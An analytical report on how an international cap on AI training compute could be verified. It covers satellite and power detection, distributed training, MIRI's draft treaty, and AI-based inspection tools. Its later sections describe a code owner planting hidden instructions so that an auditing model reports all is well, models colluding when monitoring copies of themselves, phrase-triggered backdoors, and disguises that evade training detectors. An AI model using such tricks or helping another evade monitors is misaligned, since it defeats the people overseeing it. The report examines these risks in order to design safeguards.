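Some data centers burn gas to make their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, published in August 2026, used a NASA instrument called TEMPO to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had about 770,000 chips and drew nearly a gigawatt. The study tracked the rise in emissions as the plant expanded and found far more pollution than its permit implied. This was an unusually easy case because the plant's location was known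 and it served the largest data center in the United States. It's still unclear whether the method would work on a plant half that size at an unknown location. It wouldn't help find a site that used the public grid.

A government might also build a data center underground or under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that neither infrared images nor underwater microphones would reliably reveal a working undersea site, but that satellites can monitor the specialized ships and shipyards needed to build and maintain one. They consider a site underground or inside an ordinary industrial building more likely, because it would be much easier to build and repair. Such a building might be easier to find than an undersea site once it was running, but its construction would be less noticeable.

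### Electricity records

Data centers use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls when people go home. A 400-megawatt customer would stand out in a utility's records. At 10 megawatts, inspectors would have to distinguish a suspected site from an estimated 335 to 1,325 other data centers around the world, along with bitcoin mines and factories that never shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these estimates, put the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of mid-sized commercial customers use about that much electricity.

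Inspectors would need the cooperation of the utilities, and therefore usually of the government they suspect. A rival could try to steal the utilities' records instead. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth and suspected the growth was exaggerated. Comparing a country's electricity use with its declared data centers might similarly reveal violations, but probably only very large ones. A site with its own power plant would not be a utility customer.

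Inspectors could detect a large site from monthly meter readings within weeks of its starting up, or sooner if they saw its application for a grid connection.

### Insiders and spies

A large training run is hard to keep going without technicians. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to figures that Teague and colleagues cite. At the same rate per chip, a run on 289,000 chips would stop about every ten minutes. Many repairs are done by hand, so a secret site of that size would need technicians, who would at least know that it was full of AI chips.

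Governments can pay people who know of undeclared chips or training runs to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million in awards after the company agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. But a technician in a secret government project would risk far more than a job, and the government might make it impossible to contact anyone abroad.

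Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work among their layers of verification, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten would use satellites as a first filter for large sites. The two views are compatible, since satellite images can narrow the search to a few buildings and someone who works in one can explain what it is for.

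Spies and defectors can provide information without the suspect government's permission, which official interviews with its engineers require. But nobody can predict when a source will come forward. In Iraq, a defector helped inspectors find the nuclear program only after the country had lost a war.

### From suspicion to inspection

None of these methods proves that a building contains AI chips, much less that somebody is training a forbidden model on them. Inspectors have to enter the building to find out. Countries can agree in a treaty to accept challenge inspections, but a government could still turn the inspectors away. Fear of political trouble may also keep anyone from requesting an inspection, as has happened with chemical weapons.

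False alarms also limit how small a site inspectors can look for. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent data centers, it would flag 3 to 13 of the sites above 10 megawatts, but 100 to 300 of the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts. By comparison, the chemical weapons inspectorate made only 200 industry inspections in all of 2025. The false alarm counts leave out ordinary buildings that might be disguised data centers.

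### Training spread over many sites

A cheater can spread the chips across several places. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for Clymer's software to find reliably. They expect a state could hide sites of this size if it could get the chips.

Developers already spread training over several buildings. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model in more than one data center, using roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips in total by public estimates, but Google's own fast network connected the sites. Experiments with much less communication between sites have been far smaller. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained using 20 linked copies running in parallel. A frontier run of this kind would need thousands of copies, and it is uncertain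 how well the approach works at that scale.

MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examined whether someone could link many unregistered clusters together. The draft already prohibited this, but a prohibition is hard to enforce if each cluster looks legal by itself. MIRI therefore added a limit on the total memory of the chips in an unregistered cluster. MIRI estimates that a cheater would now need five times as many clusters and almost twice as much money.

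The cheater would then have tens of thousands of small sites, all needing visits from technicians. MIRI, which drafted the agreement, judges it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, because chips would be missing, many people could report it, and an inspection of one site could lead to the others. The cost estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from small experiments to runs that nobody has tried.

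More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites has an independent 10 percent chance of being found, inspectors have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one. But finding one small cluster doesn't prove that it was part of a larger run, and its owner could claim an innocent purpose.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to detect by satellite or in electricity records, but it doesn't reduce the number of missing chips. Finishing a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days takes at least 289,000 H100s, whether they are in one building or a thousand. Distributed training therefore makes chip records more important relative to methods that look for buildings.

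### Finding the site in time

The longer a secret site is under construction or in use, the more likely it is to be detected. Suppose all the methods together have a 10 percent chance of exposing a site in any given month. If the site takes two years to build and is then used for a 100-day training run, the chance of discovery before the run ends is about 94 percent. If the site was already finished and hidden when the agreement took effect, it can be detected only during the 100-day run, and the chance is about 29 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, but any constant monthly rate gives the same pattern. A thorough search at the start of an agreement, when governments first declare their chips, could be more useful than years of watching for new construction.

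The other side also needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their stock of computing keeps doubling every six months. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have more chips, so the leader would have less than half as long to notice and react.

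Catching cheaters sooner costs more. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend on computing growing throughout the pause. An agreement that also restricted chip production should therefore last longer.

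### Three inspections or seven

How good detection has to be depends partly on politics. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

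Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 14 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 31 percent chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better. Scientists can calculate these chances, but the calculations can't determine whether 14 percent is enough to deter cheating or 31 percent is enough to justify the risk of spying.

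Politicians can also use a real technical doubt to block an agreement they dislike. A large underground cavity muffles a nuclear explosion, and opponents of a test ban argued from the assumptions most favorable to a cheater. Supporters replied that such a test would be difficult to carry out and would have serious consequences if discovered. Both sides had some scientific support. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold, with disagreement about how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability they must find it, and how to count a run spread over many sites.

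For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, one government might be satisfied if inspectors could reliably find any site with 100,000 H100s. Another might insist on finding sites of 10,000 too, because thirty of them could together reach the cap in about 100 days. Each stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage and makes governments want to share less. Daley argues that this could go on indefinitely, with each restriction on access creating doubts that lead to new demands for access.

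Daley suggests that the two sides test detection methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and their work later became part of the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban treaty, but it took two decades. For AI, he proposes short, repeated exercises to find out what each method can detect, how fast it works and what secrets it exposes. National agencies or unofficial groups could start these without waiting for a treaty.

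## What happens to enforcement as training needs less compute

Training a dangerous model will almost certainly take less computation in five years than it does now, but the chip counts in the last section are based on the amount staying the same. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so, as Daley points out, a training run can stay under a fixed cap and still produce the kind of system the cap was meant to prevent. The enforcer then has to lower the cap and look for ever smaller clusters.

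### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose a new method lets a developer train an equally able model with a third of the FLOP. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the developer can then train a model that used to take 3×10^27. Researchers measure this progress by comparing the training compute of similarly able models from different years. This is hard to do well because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and most tests soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish good models from each other.

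A widely cited 2024 paper by Ho and others found that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 tests on a single scale and estimates a sixfold fall each year. It measures how much ability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, then attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 implying a fourfold fall each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

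Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025. It gives a yearly fall of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the levels, and an overall guess of twentyfold. The rates for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which a critic in the discussion under the paper took as a sign that the method is unreliable.

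At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that speed records for training NanoGPT, a small language model, improved only 1.6-fold a year. That figure is for a fixed dataset and model size, so it leaves out some of the ways developers make training more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

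A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 289,000 H100s over 100 days. The table starts from that number and shows how many H100s would be enough later at each rate. The last column uses 16 chips, or two ordinary AI servers, because that is the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Yearly fall | Estimate from | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
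| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 113,000 | 44,000 | 17,000 | 21 |
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8,000 | 220 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2,900 | 29 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 720 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |

Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

### Distillation and longer thinking

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

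Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce abilities that no teacher model has. The slower frontier rate is therefore the better guide if a cap takes effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If someone already has, a cap on training may not help much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best openly available models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

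Developers can also get more out of a model after training it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. By an estimate Epoch AI cites, the early ones did about as well on science and math tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. A limit on training doesn't cover the computation a model uses to answer. Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of it need a large cluster, inspectors would already be watching that cluster. That protection may not last, since the price of reaching a given level of test performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

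### What the inspectors would be looking for

At the threefold rate, the forbidden run needs 405 megawatts at first, 5 megawatts after four years and about half a megawatt after six. By the fourth year, the site would be too small for satellite software to find reliably. The 400 chips needed in the sixth year would fit in four shipping containers, and their electricity use would hardly stand out from that of ordinary businesses.

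Chip records also become less useful. If inspectors can't trace 50,000 of a country's chips, those chips are at first too few to complete one such run in 100 days. After four years they are enough for 14 runs at once, and after six years for more than 120.

Declared data centers also become harder to check. In the earlier example of a country with a million H100s, 37 random checks a year gave a 95 percent chance of catching a secret run of 10^27 FLOP. To have the same chance of catching a run that produces an equally capable model, inspectors would need about 3,100 checks a year after four years and 27,600 after six. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, 27,600 checks would produce about 28 false alarms a year in an honest country.

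The time to react also shrinks. A government that expelled the inspectors and openly used 289,000 declared chips would at first need 100 days for the training run. After four years it would need about 30 hours, and after six a little over three hours, if the work still divided well among that many chips.

If the compute needed for training keeps falling, enforcers will have to search ordinary offices and eventually homes, not just industrial sites. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable by the time a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An enforcer that tried anyway would have to know what people were doing on millions of private computers, and it could use that knowledge for many purposes besides regulating AI. The claim that a cap requires sweeping surveillance is strongest in this situation. Yudkowsky's argument that restraint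 only buys time also rests partly on the falling need for compute.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest attempt to deal with falling compute requirements is a draft treaty from MIRI, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They agree that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the requirements kept falling, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The treaty would instead set the cap low, gather the chips together and stop research that reduces the compute needed for training.

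The November 2025 version has these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The ban starts below the level of leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24. People could keep using those models. Anyone can download many of them, so governments can't realistically stop people from running them but might stop large modifications, which is why there is a separate limit on further training.

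Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find all its clusters above the limit, move them into declared sites if necessary, and register every chip in them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

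The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume that the chips use low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's maximum speed, and run at 50 percent of that higher maximum. Under the assumptions used elsewhere in this report, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

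Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They call their own limit "likely to be challenging", and say it might still have to drop to eight chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same numbers and notes that 16 chips is already twice what the book calls clearly safe.

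The November draft requires an executive council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. In the companion text, a council of 15 decides by majority, which removes that veto but would probably be harder to get both governments to accept.

Under the draft, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Production would stop wherever that wasn't possible, and the council could limit how many chips the world makes in a year. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the training thresholds for 30 days if waiting were dangerous. Some way to revise the thresholds seems essential, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends one even for thresholds that only trigger reporting.

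### Policing research

The most contentious part of the draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because a limit on chips alone would let AI keep improving through better methods. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, which could weaken the treaty without the warning that steady progress would give. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself, roughly two years' progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

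One objection is that inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The draft relies instead on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside high-risk organizations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Keeping track of that many people is manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

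The treaty would have one technical check on research. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden work. This check wouldn't catch a small group trying a different approach on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a group might escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and that a government unwilling to open its military data centers may not open its secret laboratories either.

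AI itself may be a bigger problem for the plan. The draft reflects an August 2025 judgment that existing systems didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. By October 2026, Tadepalli could cite AI companies reporting that their systems did speed it up. In Tadepalli's model, which holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, AI progress drives further progress and keeps accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, which a cap would create, so the risk under a cap may well be lower. Even so, interviewing scientists won't be enough if a declared data center can legally run AI systems that do the same work. Inspectors would have to look at what people ask those systems to do, which is far more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a model.

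Enforcement also raises concerns about freedom. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen. The precedent is awkward because American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government dropped its best-known case, against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could decide. A gentler precedent is the center that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work.

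Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that these measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow powers and joint control by several countries. If they are right about superintelligence, this is a good argument against having no cap at all, but a weaker one against a higher cap without the limits on research.

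### How long a cap has to hold

These difficulties matter less if the cap is temporary or starts well below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose such a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. A cap at 10^24 leaves a thousandfold margin. Compliant runs would stay safe for a little over six years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and for three years if it fell tenfold. The margin also makes early mistakes tolerable, since a run on a hidden cluster that slightly exceeded the cap would still be far from producing a dangerous model. A cap at 10^27 would have no margin and would need lowering in its first year.

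The compute requirement might also fall more slowly once a cap was in place. All these rates come from years in which developers were using increasing amounts of compute, and some improvements help mainly in large runs. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas at larger scale, preventing larger runs would stop part of it.

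That evidence is at most suggestive, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. People can keep improving data under a cap. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers who can't run large tests will probably make slower progress.

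A successful slowdown would make the enforcer's job much easier. If limits on chips and research reduced the yearly fall in the compute needed for training from threefold to 1.3-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run that takes 289,000 chips today would still take about 21,000 after ten years, instead of five at the threefold rate. The 21,000 chips would draw 29 megawatts, enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding them.

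Scher and colleagues want to be able to hold the cap for decades because they don't expect a quick solution to alignment, though they allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially. After five years at the threefold rate, the run would need about 1,200 chips and 1.7 megawatts, and inspectors would be searching business premises but not homes. At the tenfold rate, three chips would be enough. Barnett thinks any restraint longer than a few months would probably need some limits on research. That seems too pessimistic if the threefold rate is right and the cap has a wide margin, but reasonable if the newer estimates are closer.

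## What AI could do in monitoring and how capable it must be

As training needs less compute, inspectors have to make more checks, search for smaller sites and sort through more false alarms. AI could take over much of that work. Most monitoring tasks need only narrow software or a language model like those already on sale, not the superhuman AI Nanny that Goertzel imagined.

### Satellite images and camera footage

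Software that compares satellite images has to recognize buildings, cooling equipment and construction work, and ignore shadows and seasonal changes. In Joshua Clymer's small test, software missed every data center below 10 megawatts. A more intelligent system might not do much better, because a small data center can look like a hotel from above.

Developers usually train a detector on thousands of labeled images. *From YOLO to VLMs* (Premarathna and Hewageegana, 2025) compares a detector trained on 83,566 satellite images with general models that take both images and text. The general models worked from written instructions about what a wastewater plant looks like, with few or no examples, and the paper presents them as an efficient alternative to training a detector. An inspectorate could use such models to look for a new type of site before it had many examples, though these models were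 tested on wastewater plants, which have distinctive tanks that nobody tries to hide.

Nuclear inspectors already use AI to review camera footage. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is rolling out a tool that picks out moments when something relevant may have happened. The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it can cut the number of events that need a close look from 700 in six months to 11. The Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters but doesn't give a miss rate, which an inspectorate would find more useful than a figure for the time saved.

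*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that inspectors train a separate, very narrow model for each camera and area of interest, because plants differ and labeled pictures are scarce. Each model adds a small yes-or-no classifier to a general vision model. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes more flexible software that responds to typed descriptions and was tried in a training exercise. Either kind could watch the doors and server racks of a declared data center.

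### Trade records

If every record has a serial number, an ordinary database can match chips sold with chips declared. Matching gets harder when a company's name appears in several languages, an invoice says only "computer parts", or a shipment passes through shell companies. Language models can read such documents and suggest which ones belong together, for an analyst to check. The inspectorate mainly needs access to the records, as Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs figures showed.

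Even a low error rate could create a lot of work. Suppose a country has five million chips in 625,000 servers, and the software wrongly lists 0.1 percent of the servers as missing. Inspectors would have 625 false leads to follow, about three times the number of industrial inspections the chemical weapons inspectorate carried out in 2025.

### Telling training from other work

Three studies from 2026 suggest that small programs can classify workloads fairly well, at least when nobody is disguising the work. Harack and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this reliably.

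They rely on the physical effects of training. Training runs a piece of text through the model (the "forward pass"), then calculates how to adjust each of the model's settings (the "backward pass"). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among 400 simple decision trees. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the samples that contained no training. They then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the classifier. In the last round,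 they designed the disguises with full knowledge of the previous classifier. The retrained classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of these disguises when their type was missing from its training data. On machines with several chips, it caught at least 99.6 percent.

A chip's owner could forge these readings unless the hardware protects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. From five seconds of data, their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy. The disguise hardest to detect mixed small training updates with a lot of inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule for detecting the brief dip in power during each update. The disguises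 they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But they tested only one chip, and a large data center would need many probes.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that detects training from a single power meter for a whole facility. Chips in a training run compute together and then exchange results, so the facility's power rises and falls about once a second. The software uses a method from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifts. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, varying the amount of work enormously from step to step. Even then, the software caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day.

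In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. If the same held for large models, a developer hiding a run that normally takes 289,000 H100s for 100 days would need roughly 560,000 to 1.06 million of them. The power data came from a simulation, though, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

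All three methods show whether chips are training, but not how large the run is. They would therefore be most useful at sites where the owner has declared only inference.

### Reading code and logs

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested whether a language model can inspect private code without revealing it. The model runs inside a protected computer and answers an outside verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Four sessions could be enough to extract a 256-bit secret key, so a treaty would need a limit on all sessions combined.

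Rowstron tried the system on published code for 21 computer science papers, in a setup that imitated the protected computer. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When the verifier had the wrong paper, the system always detected the mismatch. With the right paper, it gave five unexpected answers about whether the code implemented the paper and produced its results, and these seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them. It was less consistent on three vaguer questions, such as whether the code was of production quality. For those questions, 18 of 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers but kept the code the same. A current language model can apparently detect that code is for something else entirely, but an inspector shouldn't rely on a single answer about the code's quality.

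The tests used a leading model on its maker's servers, so the maker would see some of the code. Running a smaller model inside the protected computer would keep the code private, but the smaller model would reason less well. Its weaker reasoning is less of a problem now that downloadable models have improved.

The owner of the code can also cheat by hiding instructions in a file that tell the model to report that all is well. Rowstron can't prevent this, but both sides sign a record of everything the model read, so the trick leaves evidence. A court could order a company to produce that record. A government that cheated on a treaty would probably refuse to hand it over, so the record would be a weaker deterrent between states.

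### Inspector agents in a sealed room

Cankaya would use language models in a similar way inside the sealed room, where computers recheck sampled workloads. After the computers confirm what a workload was, an "inspector agent" would read it and judge whether it broke the rules. The agent could see customers' questions, the model's answers and other confidential data. As with the other checks, only a short verdict that all the parties' computers agree on would leave the room.

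An early inspector agent by Hausenloy and Li uses Anthropic's Claude to read a chip's power, temperature and similar data. It estimates whether the chip was used for training and how large the model was, gives a confidence level and cites its evidence. Cankaya also wants agents that can judge what people used a model for. The agents could recheck old records as they improve, so a cheater would have to guess what future software could detect.

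Requiring agreement works well for arithmetic, which gives the same result on any computer that correctly follows the same steps, but less well for judgments. If each party uses a different language model, the models will sometimes give different answers on a borderline case, and the room will release no verdict. If they all use the same model, they will get the same answer even when it is wrong.

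Inspector agents would also make it easier for a cheater to dismiss an alarm as a malfunction, because language models sometimes misread their inputs. Suppose an agent checks 3,800 workloads a year, wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones and catches 90 percent of the violations. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP in a country with a million H100s would account for about three of those workloads. The agent would raise about 38 false alarms and two or three real ones, and a guilty government could claim that the real ones were also false.

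An inspectorate could avoid much of this problem by using the agent only to decide what to inspect more closely. For a cap on training, that inspection can be exact, because a computer can rerun the work and count the operations. The agent's mistakes would then waste time but wouldn't decide the verdict. A rule against harmful uses of AI has no such exact test, so someone who broke it could much more easily dismiss an accusation as a false alarm.

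### Drafting findings

An inspectorate also has to write up its evidence in a form governments will accept. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The briefs received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. Judges found them clear and well organized but weaker in legal analysis. Some legal research tools cite sources that don't exist, even when they can look up real documents. A language model can therefore write a useful draft, but a person has to check every piece of evidence before the inspectorate accuses anyone.

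### Minimum capability for each task

The table gives the least capable system that could plausibly do each job. The last row covers shutting down chips, which isn't monitoring but is included for comparison.

| Task | Minimum capability | Access | Authority | Harm if misused or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare satellite images | Image recognition | Commercial images | None | Wasted inspections; exposure of military sites |
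| Match trade records | Database, with a language model for unclear records | Customs and sales records | Right to demand records | Suspicion of honest companies; leaked trade secrets |
| Detect training from power use | Small statistical program | Meter or probe on site | Right to install it | Missed runs; clues to how a developer trains |
| Rerun sampled workloads | Exact arithmetic on AI chips | Confidential data in a sealed room | Right to demand the data | Leaked models or customer data |
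| Judge what a workload was for | Strong language model | The same data | The same right | False alarms that give cheaters cover |
| Read code and logs | Strong language model | Private files | Right to question the owner | False all-clear because of planted text |
| Draft findings | Language model and human reviewer | All the evidence | None; officials sign | False accusation |
| Shut down chips | Timer and digital key | Control channel to the chips | Right to stop lawful work | Loss of a country's AI services; blackmail |

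### Can a weaker AI check a stronger one?

A weaker system can check a stronger one when the check depends on physics or arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can't understand language, but it detected the training of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training requires a backward pass no matter how intelligent the model is. A very capable AI might find better ways to disguise training than people have tried, though many disguises so far have made training slower or more expensive.

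A weak checker will find it harder to judge what something means, because a stronger model may give it a convincing but false explanation. *Treaty-Following AI* cites evidence that a common way of training models on human feedback can make them better at persuading people without making them more accurate.

Using a stronger checker helps less if it is closely related to the model it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula from reliability engineering. If two systems each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

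chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two AI systems check for faults and each misses 10 percent of them. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of faults get past both. That rises to 5.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and at a correlation of 1 the second system adds nothing. Adding more similar checkers doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth less than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

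A weaker model from another developer may be a better checker than a second copy of the strongest model, because a model that monitors a copy of itself may help the copy evade detection. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that research on controlling AI already uses trusted weaker models as monitors for this reason.

### Could rivals trust a monitor that one of them built?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, how many components it shares with the system it audits, and how hard it would be to forge the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. By this standard, an American system checking Chinese data centers could score well, since it would be independent of China. But China would still have reason to fear that the system was being used to steal secrets or fabricate violations. The grades only measure protection against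 cheating by the party being audited, so a treaty would also need safeguards against a dishonest auditor.

Inspecting the monitor's hardware won't fully resolve these fears. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace amounts of other elements in its silicon, which even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A language model is also hard to inspect, and its builder could train it to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase.

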